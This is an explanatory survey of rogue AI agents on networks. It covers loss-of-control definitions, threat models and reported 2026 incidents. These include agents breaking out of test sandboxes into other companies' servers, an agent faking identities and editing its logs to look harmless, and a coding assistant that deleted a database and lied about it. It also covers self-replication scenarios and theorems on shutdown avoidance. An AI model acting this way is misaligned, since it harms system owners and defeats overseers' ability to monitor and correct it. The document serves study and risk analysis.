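# Rogue AI agents on communication networks: threat models, diverging goals and the limits of human oversight

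## What rogue AI, loss of control and a threat model mean

An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending requests over a network. Companies and private users now give such agents wide access to the internet, and in 2026 several agents got into computers that nobody meant them to enter. Those incidents have given practical importance to the old question of whether AI agents with the wrong goals could use the internet and other communication networks against people's interests before anyone stops them.

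A rogue AI agent is one that acts against the intentions of everyone responsible for it, whatever the cause. An agent that steals data because a criminal told it to is not rogue, since it does what the person running it wants. Some researchers dislike the word. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Scientific American to the phrase "going rogue" for agents that people had built to find software exploits and that then found them. Her objection doesn't apply to the definition used here, which doesn't depend on the agent's motive. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server because its developers set up a test badly is still rogue, since none of them wanted it to do that.

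Loss of control is different, and usually much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases where at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The review's chapter on the subject distinguishes these scenarios from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend.

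Others define loss of control more broadly. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, includes any state in which an operator is "no longer able to prevent or constrain undesired and unintended outcomes" or to return the system to a safe state, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events. Journalists often use the term more broadly still. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport quotes a technology reporter who used "loss-of-control scenario" for the July 2026 hack in which an OpenAI system broke into another company's server to get the answers to a test.

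*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from earlier work that grades an event by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A "deviation" scores low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can interrupt it, while "strict" loss of control is both severe and persistent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report on how AI companies use their own agents, describes the 2026 incidents as bounded. Only strict loss of control comes close to what the Safety Report means by the term.

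An agent can go rogue while people keep control of it. Uuk and colleagues define alignment as a system robustly pursuing the objectives its developers intend, and they argue that a misaligned system may still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. At least in theory, people can also lose control without any agent going rogue. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates "adversarial" loss of control, where an AI system works to undermine the people overseeing it, from "accidental" loss of control, where people come to depend on AI too heavily or many agents interact faster than anyone can supervise. Accidental loss of control does not require any single agent to have a bad goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passively ceding control as losing it, whereas the Safety Report's chapter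 covers only the active form.

Part of the confusion arises because few people define control, a complaint that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes about most of the literature. The missing definition matters little when an agent turns up on a stranger's server, because everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. It matters more when an organisation's managers approve whatever their agents propose, because people could disagree about whether the managers are still in control.

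### How a threat model breaks the question up

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps that would lead to it, and what would have to be true for each step to happen. It turns a vague worry into claims that people can check one at a time.

The Safety Report gives a minimal threat model for loss of control, with three conditions that would all have to hold. AI systems would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, such as hiding their behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to rein them in. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people would have to deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. For this last condition, the Safety Report considers how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the agent can reach, such as the internet, and what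 its permissions allow. An agent with access to cloud computing could in principle set up new machines for itself, while a customer service chatbot lacks that opportunity, however capable its underlying model is.

The scenario fails if any one condition fails, so much research tests the conditions separately. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models include as ingredients of loss of control, among them deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They concluded that the evidence overall makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality and direction of the evidence, not estimating a probability, and the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The Safety Report lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in researchers' knowledge.

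### Where a diverging goal comes from

The propensity condition depends on what agents pursue. Goal divergence is a difference between what an agent pursues and what its developer or user intended. It may be present from training or arise while the agent is working. A "goal" here is the outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps working towards, even when something blocks the way, and the term does not imply wishes or consciousness. The Safety Report likewise defines deception and related capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

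A misspecified objective is a goal or reward that omits or distorts part of what the people who set it wanted. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described an Australian man whose AI assistant resorted to hacking after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. He presumably took for granted that the assistant would not hack anything to get a booking, but his request did not include that limit.

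Developers make the same mistake with the scores they use in training, which results in reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at persuading human graders, but their answers did not become more accurate.

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example, which the Safety Report also uses, is an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the scores could not favour one goal over the other.

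Finally, an agent can pick up a goal during a run. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, notes that over a long task an agent may drift from its objective or improvise workarounds with no attacker involved. It cites a web-browsing agent that, after its search came back "not found", collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Reaching the owner had become a goal that no user had set. This fits Bengio's definition, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, of an autonomous, goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of the ones people gave it.

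These sources can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The fitness-class hack, for example, could also look like a workaround that the assistant found partway through the task. A lot of harm also involves no diverging goal. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and paired each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent had done its task but missed an ordinary hazard. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five, which suggests that the problem in these cases was missing information more than a bad goal.

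### Four kinds of rogue activity

The definition of a rogue agent depends on intentions rather than damage, so it covers events of very different severity. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that people who miss the differences will overreact to some events and underreact to others.

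Breaking in is unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut estimates that such attacks cause trillions of dollars of damage worldwide each year. He still calls the problem largely manageable, because much of defence is finding and fixing weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them.

Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to hold the agent. This is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer environment designed to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A developer can still switch off an agent that has broken out if the model is still running on the developer's hardware.

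Full escape would remove that option. It would require autonomous replication, meaning that the agent copies itself to new hardware and keeps the copies running without human help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "rogue replication", in which a population of agents finds its own computing power, evades shutdown and outlives the task it was deployed for. Once such a population is loose, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. Copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, already operate outside their developer's control, though normally under the control of whoever downloaded them.

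Insider infiltration, by contrast, is a threat within the company that builds the models. It involves a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously inside the developer's own systems without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could hide among plenty of legitimate activity. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, leading developers acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time to speed up their research.

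When Sourbut wrote on 9 October 2026, breaking in and breaking out had both happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". "Rogue AI" in a headline could refer to any of the four, but only the last two look much like loss of control in the Safety Report's sense.

### Too fast to stop, too slow to notice

Whether people could step in depends on time, and oversight can fail at either end of the scale.

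In the fastest cases, agents act before a person can react. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many agents automatically competing for a resource, such as energy or the available cash in a financial market, and exhausting it before anyone can intervene. Adding supervisors would not help much if each needs minutes to understand the situation. For accidental cases like this, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up beforehand and modeled on the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange.

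When control is lost gradually, there may be no moment at which anyone would think to intervene. People could rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to do without them, or can no longer agree to turn them off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes this kind of process inside AI developers, where staff delegate more and more research until humans no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise any of it. It notes that OpenAI has reported using 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day in its research organisation. Nobody reads all of that work closely, and each new step in delegation looks much like the last.

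Length also causes a more mundane problem, because activity can continue while nobody is watching and its traces can go unnoticed long afterwards. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. According to McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, it found that its Claude models had compromised real systems at three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, months before the review. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but had not checked them for such break-ins. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has generally fallen behind what AI systems can do.

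Sudden and gradual loss of control need different remedies. An annual audit is too infrequent to stop an intrusion that lasts a few hours, and an automatic cut-off does nothing about a company that gradually stops reviewing its agents' work over two years.

### Why networks matter

A rogue agent confined to one disconnected machine could do only local damage. A network gives it a route to other machines. Sourbut points out that anything on the internet is in principle open to unauthorised access, and that even systems people have deliberately disconnected from it are sometimes breached. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence planning, describes a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor with the "speed, reach, and scale of software".

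Networks also let agents coordinate, sometimes through channels that nobody built for this. The security firm CovertSwarm describes how OpenAI's test agents used a shared service for distributing software packages as a message board, linking agents that were supposed to work separately.

Networks are also a target in themselves. Criminals already assemble botnets, networks of compromised computers under one controller, and an AI agent could do the same. Gruetzemacher lists network infrastructure among the things an AI system would need to operate at a global scale. People would therefore try to contain such a system partly by cutting off network infrastructure, which they also depend on.

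There are three main views on the risk of losing control of AI agents. The first is that agents with diverging goals will tend to seize computers and networks, because computing power, access and continued operation are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert presents the second view, that the failures so far are failures of containment and do not show an AI system independently choosing to escape. The third view, which underlies *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, is that the main thing to watch for is people gradually handing control to AI agents, which requires no break-in.

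## How the literature describes rogue AI on networks

Writers on rogue AI describe much the same danger in different forms. Some write stories about the future with specific dates, some treat the agent as they would a hacker, and some rate events on a warning scale, while journalists mostly write about machines that escape. Each form comes with assumptions about the agent's goals, who gets hurt and what would help, and readers can easily mistake these assumptions for findings.

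### Dated scenarios

*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* is a detailed scenario about agents spreading over networks. It branches off *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project about a race to build superhuman AI. In this branch, a model that can copy itself across cloud computers without help exists by early 2026. About six months later, a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with a mission, an instruction to replicate and some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running.

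Of these agents, 70% try to earn money, legally or not, and spend most of it on more computing power. Another 20% do cyberwarfare, usually with a state's resources, because states like weapons that are hard to trace. About 7% have other goals, such as helping as many people as possible or spreading a particular message. The last 3% are destructive, in some cases because a curious person told an agent to "end humanity" to see what would happen.

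The percentages are judgement calls. They assume that each group grows with its starting resources and what it reinvests, and shrinks as defenders shut down its agents. The money-makers do well on both sources of growth. The destructive group stays small because governments target it first, though agents from the other groups keep drifting into it.

Few of these agents have diverging goals, since most do what the people who launched them asked. The author calls them rogue because nobody can control them any more, whatever their owners intended. The remedies in the story would therefore work the same way regardless of the agents' goals. Governments monitor computing power and make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

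By December 2026, nobody had reported anything like 100,000 self-sustaining instances. In October, Sourbut still called full escape hypothetical. At the end of that month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI was coming soon. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the models they studied in early 2026 could hide going rogue on a larger scale, according to a forum summary, *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*. A hidden population is still conceivable, but the one in the Timeline isn't hidden anyway, since news outlets cover it and governments set up teams to hunt it.

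The best-documented actual break-ins began in tests that developers and evaluators were running on advanced models, rather than with an open release. The closest match to the money-making group may be a Chinese agent that reportedly diverted its host system's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, lists it among three incidents from March but does not mention the agent copying itself.

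OpenAI's real agents probably had enough hacking skill to do what the Timeline describes. The Timeline's rogue agents hack about as well as human professionals in November 2026, and OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown software flaw on their way to Hugging Face. But the Timeline's scenario also requires sustained growth. Even if the rogue agents started with 1,000 copies in June, their number would have to double roughly every three weeks to reach 100,000 by November, net of the copies defenders shut down. Researchers at METR disagree about whether minimally capable rogue agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

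*What if Agent-4 breaks out*, by the same author, compares four other stories. In two of them, the AI escapes unnoticed, keeps improving quickly and has access to advanced robotics. Humanity loses within about a year in one and within a month in the other. In another, *AI and Leviathan*, weak agents leak onto the internet and spread like a computer worm. People notice, countries take over their own computing and telecoms infrastructure, and rogue AI ends up as one problem among many. The comparison shows how much each ending depends on assumptions about stealth and speed, which a reader can accept or reject before reading the plot. The author says it isn't about which story is most plausible.

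A reader on LessWrong objected that *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* underrated persuasion, arguing that agents at roughly human level would put some of their early effort into building human followings. The author agreed that this was worth exploring, but thought the number of agents could not exceed a few million because the more capable models need too much hardware.

### Intruder, insider or botnet

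Security specialists ask whether an agent had the means, motive and opportunity, as they would with any attacker. These match the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control fairly well, with motive in place of propensity.

Means are the easiest to test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a test suite called RepliBench that splits autonomous replication into component abilities, including getting hold of the model's own parameters, installing them on new machines and obtaining money or computing power. Opportunity is also fairly concrete. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, August 2026) reviewed that summer's incidents and found three shared conditions, all under human control: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

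Defenders usually plan around an attacker's motive, such as money or secrets, but this approach fits rogue AI less well. The Institute for Security and Technology judged that the agents were focused on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and were not pursuing any broader goal. An agent's next target could then be almost anything that helps with its task. Jacqui Muller, a researcher interviewed in *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026), isn't much concerned with whether the AI wanted to attack, but worries that it could find weaknesses, combine methods and cross from one organisation to another without a person directing each step. Ignoring motive is reasonable when repelling an attack, but it doesn't help defenders predict the next one.

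The remedy also depends on whether the agent resembles an intruder or an insider. Defenders keep intruders out by fixing flaws and protecting passwords, but an insider already has access, so they narrow its permissions and watch what it does. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* addresses the insider problem with a new category, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success. The same agent can play both roles, as OpenAI's agents did when they were insiders at OpenAI and intruders at Hugging Face.

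Another remedy, used against botnets, is to find the controller and cut it off. That would not have worked well for Hugging Face in July. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) relays METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had formed teams, and it mentions no central controller. OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them all, but a victim had no way to do so.

Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, use "out of scope" for touching systems that the client never authorised. Potter applies the term to OpenAI's agents in *The OpenAI agents didn’t go rogue. They went out of scope, together*. It suits OpenAI's test, where the attacking was intended and only the boundary failed. It suits the Australian fitness-class assistant much less, because nobody had asked it to attack anything.

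### A scale of warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies a Cold War intelligence method to AI. American agencies listed events that might come before an attack, such as troop movements, and watched for them. In the paper, an "indicator" is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred, in a laboratory or in real use.

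They propose seven indicators. Scheming means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned, deception means systematically creating false beliefs, and manipulation means exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight. Self-preservation covers avoiding shutdown or correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition covers getting access, permissions or other outside resources beyond what the system was allowed. The other two are goal misgeneralisation and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour after release. The evidence then goes on a scale with five warning levels above a baseline:

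| Level | Name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
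| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face break-in at Level 2, together with Anthropic's three cases and a set of incidents during UK AISI's testing. It reasoned that the agents had reached real systems and that the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

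That rating is hard to reconcile with the scale. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, the other being goal misgeneralisation, and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. In the worst UK AISI case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The institute found three indicators there, and Techdirt quotes UK AISI's report that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The three indicators and the concealment are two of the four marks of Level 4. The other two were missing, since UK AISI reported no resulting harm and such incidents were not widespread. The table doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all four. Level 1 is also arguable, because all these events began as tests.

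An older case raises the same difficulty. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a company's live database, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the deletion was irreversible. They link this to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident therefore involved three indicators, concealment and real harm before the scale existed. The report does not state what the level was when it was published, and the levels may work better as a checklist for discussing an incident than as a measurement.

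The scale also has trouble with slow change. The Institute for Security and Technology's newsletter interview, *Q&A* (2026), borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to describe how people would lose control of AI. Yet the scale's seven indicators all concern what the AI system does, and none measures how much people depend on it. A company that gradually stopped checking its agents' work over two years would stay at Level 0 if no incident occurred. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends also tracking whether safeguards keep working over time, since ordinary variation in how people operate a system can gradually weaken them.

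### "Escaped" and "broke free"

Most people first learned about the subject from headlines. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by comparing the July break-in to science fiction. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) describes a "gang" of agents that "escaped the lab".

Several writers object that this language gives software motives it doesn't have. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that AI cannot act independently and that calling it rogue lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. Higgins adds that nobody appears to have restricted the agents from hacking outside servers, so what they did was unexpected but not forbidden. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, compares the agents to a satnav that is told to reach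 the airport as fast as possible and plots a route straight through a park.

The objection is strongest on the question of who is responsible. OpenAI had asked its models for "advanced exploitation" and had reduced the safeguards for the test, and a story about machines breaking free draws attention away from both decisions. That story may even benefit the company. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

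In some reported cases, agents have acted against explicit instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology describes another OpenAI model that spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox so that it could post publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Krueger recounts how Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. Neither case requires the software to have feelings or a plan.

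The usual reply to the objection to the word "rogue" is that the behaviour can be dangerous whatever people call it, and some of the critics agree. Techdirt's Glyn Moody dismisses the word as clickbait but still finds the incidents worrying. Furze (2026) goes further in *Rogue AI* and argues that none of the recent cases is a rogue AI, and that this is why people should worry. This seems right. Break-ins might be rare if agents broke into computers only when they had somehow turned against people, but agents are routinely given hard tasks and loose limits.

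"Escaped" has a more practical flaw because it suggests the model has left its developer's hardware. The word also groups different kinds of events. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, found that the year's headlines covered four separate failures, one of them in a controlled study that used a decoy system. SoftwareSeni's *AI Model Risk and Rogue Agents* recommends UK AISI's phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour" when precision matters. The phrase implies nothing about the agent's motive or location.

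### Base rates, costs and defenders

All these descriptions focus on the agent, and all except the scenarios start from cases where something has already gone wrong, which makes it hard to know how common such cases are. Krueger writes, "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." But he doesn't estimate how many agents were running, and whether three is a lot depends on that number.

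The available figures vary widely. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic's review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 runs across 122 evaluations, according to SoftwareSeni, which is closer to one in 12. Part of the gap is probably due to UK AISI's set-up, which allowed internet access and had the misuse filters switched off. Neither figure is a reliable guide to ordinary use. If Anthropic's lower rate did hold there, a company starting 50,000 agent runs a day would still have about two cases daily.

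The agent's costs get even less attention. An agent that leaves its developer's hardware has to find and pay for machines, or steal them and keep control of them. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost $480,000 a day. In one of Anthropic's test runs, a Claude model tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number, but found a free way around the problem. However, agents don't face the risk of prison, which deters human criminals.

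Headlines also often omit defenders, who did fairly well in 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, largely with AI-based defences, and the volunteer in the UK AISI case rejected the malicious code. Defenders fit more easily into analogies from computing and biology. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) compares agents to computer worms, which stop spreading when they run out of vulnerable machines. Perrigo's *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026) suggests comparing them to introduced plants and animals, most of which never establish themselves, although the few that do can be nearly impossible to remove.

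The Timeline handles this better than most of the literature because the people fighting the rogue agents have interests of their own. In early 2027 a cloud provider notices that a very capable AI is renting its machines. Reporting this would probably mean losing the hardware without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model and sells access to it.

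## The case that divergent goals lead agents to seize computers and networks

The oldest argument for expecting AI agents to take over computers doesn't require a malicious goal or a criminal giving orders. Almost any goal would do, including a dull one. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build AI agents that can make long plans and carry them out at least as well as skilled humans.
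2. Some of these agents will have goals that differ from what their developers and users intended.
3. An agent can achieve almost any goal more fully, or more reliably, with more computing power, more access to other systems and more time to run.
4. Communication networks lead to computing power and to other people's systems, and they connect machines on which copies of an agent could keep running after its owner shut down the original.
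5. Capable agents with diverging goals will therefore tend to take over computers on networks, and to resist anyone who tries to remove them.

Few people still dispute that capable agents will exist, especially since the Hugging Face break-in. Unintended goals aren't very controversial either, since reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation both occur in ordinary training. Networks also suit an agent's needs unusually well, because an agent can run on a stolen server, whereas a human thief gains only what the server sells for.

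Most of the dispute is about whether an agent that would benefit from seizing computers and networks will seize them. The conclusion is only that such agents tend to seize them, so a few well-behaved agents don't refute it.

### From a chess robot to six premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its modern form. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) described several "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful. It would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

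Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however engineers built it. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so letting someone switch it off would be a very bad choice by that goal. More hardware would improve its play, and nothing in the goal gives it a reason to avoid taking hardware that belongs to others. Omohundro also doubted that people could stop such a system from rewriting its own code, because it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

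He also claimed that a system able to improve itself would become more rational, a point some later versions of the argument drop. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A self-improving system would find and remove such flaws. Over time it would come to resemble the ideal agent of economics, which always acts to get the highest expected score on a fixed measure of success, called a utility function. With a few unusual exceptions, it would also protect that measure from changes. A chess-playing system, for example, would do so because a future version with a different goal would play less chess.

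This claim would explain why inconsistent real systems should become as consistent as the agent in the argument. But today's agents get their habits mostly from a developer's training, and it is much less clear that they have become that consistent.

A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), restates each drive as a conditional. If the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, the system should try to get them. The argument is hard to deny, but it applies to an actual system only if the conditions are true of that system. The Australian man's booking assistant, for example, would gain nothing from a second server once it had booked a place in the fitness class.

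The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012, in a passage quoted in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He held that some intermediate, or instrumental, goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same instrumental ones.

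Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument that AI could take power from humanity into six premises about the world before 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would get them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

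Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. Such estimates are made by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each conditional on the ones before it, so the result can be low even if every premise is more likely than not. For example, six premises at 60% each give just under 5%.

Carlsmith avoids relying on utility functions, so his version of the argument doesn't need Omohundro's claim about rationality. He also explains how a power-seeking agent would differ from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't "trying to not get cleaned up". A capable agent might change its behaviour in response to the people trying to remove it, so the size of the initial damage is a poor guide to how the event will end.

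A dangerous goal could come from the agent itself. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* allows for agents that set their own subgoals, and such an agent could decide to acquire servers without anyone telling it to. A developer could inspect the assigned goal, find it harmless and miss the subgoal that leads to a break-in.

### A theorem about staying switched on

For years the argument rested on examples and intuition. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether pursuing goals really leads agents to seek power, or whether the worry just came from imagining machines as people.

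The setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made up of states, like the positions in a board game. In each state, the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result the agent could get from there. In symbols:

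Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V(s) is the most reward an agent with that function could collect from state s onwards. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

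Power here means how well an agent could do, on average, across the goals it might have had. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

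For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down permanently and having a free choice among k other end states. The reward for each end state, including shutdown, comes independently from the same continuous distribution, and delay does not reduce it. Each of the k + 1 rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(k + 1), and avoiding it is optimal with probability k/(k + 1).

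| Other end states (k) | Probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The agent in this example places no value on survival. It avoids shutdown because the thing it does value is usually somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming independent random draws, by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its values among the states. With ten end states and ten different rewards, the top reward lands on shutdown in a tenth of the shuffles, so avoiding shutdown is again optimal in 90% of them. For more complicated worlds, they prove that if the outcomes available by keeping options open contain a copy of those available by closing them, at least as many shuffles favour keeping options open as favour closing them. The guarantee for these worlds is therefore closer to "at least half"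 than to 90%.

The shutdown result covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards. Under most reward functions, the optimal strategy is to avoid dying straight away, because dying leads only to the "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final situations within reach.

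They conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. This is a large gap for agents on networks, because the theorem gives much stronger support to the claim that they would resist removal than to the claim that they would seize computers.

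### Objections and replies

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects the number of options. An agent that chose among the ten end states at random would also avoid shutdown nine times out of ten. The figure also depends on how one divides possible outcomes into end states. If the nine alternatives are slight variations on one outcome and carry nearly the same reward, the probability falls towards 50%.

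The assumption that an agent loses no reward by avoiding shutdown matters even more. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, either through wasted effort or through a penalty its designers built in. With nine alternatives to shutdown, resisting is then optimal about 40% of the time. If resisting lowers the reward by 0.9, it is optimal only about 3.5% of the time. Designers who can make an agent take such a loss into account therefore have a lot of influence over whether it resists. But it is hard to ensure that avoiding the loss becomes one of the agent's actual goals, because a penalty in training could instead teach it to resist only when nobody is checking.

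Designers also don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people want to know what agents will do given the choices developers will really make. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about those choices, he says, shows at most that developers need to use some judgement. Choosing a safe reward function may be very hard, but in Thorstad's view that needs a separate argument.

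Making few assumptions also limits which instrumental goals a theorem can establish. Thorstad draws on results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if little is assumed about the designers, agents would tend to converge on only a few aims: preserving their options, keeping their current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Acquiring other people's computers isn't one of these aims, though it might follow in a setting where more machines mean more options.

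Thorstad also examines a formal model that does deal with resources directly, the Regional Allocation Model. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to get the highest total score. The agent loses nothing by draining a region whose condition doesn't affect its score. This result depends heavily on whether the agent cares about the regions where people live. If it gave some weight to people's interests, it would have something to lose by draining those regions.

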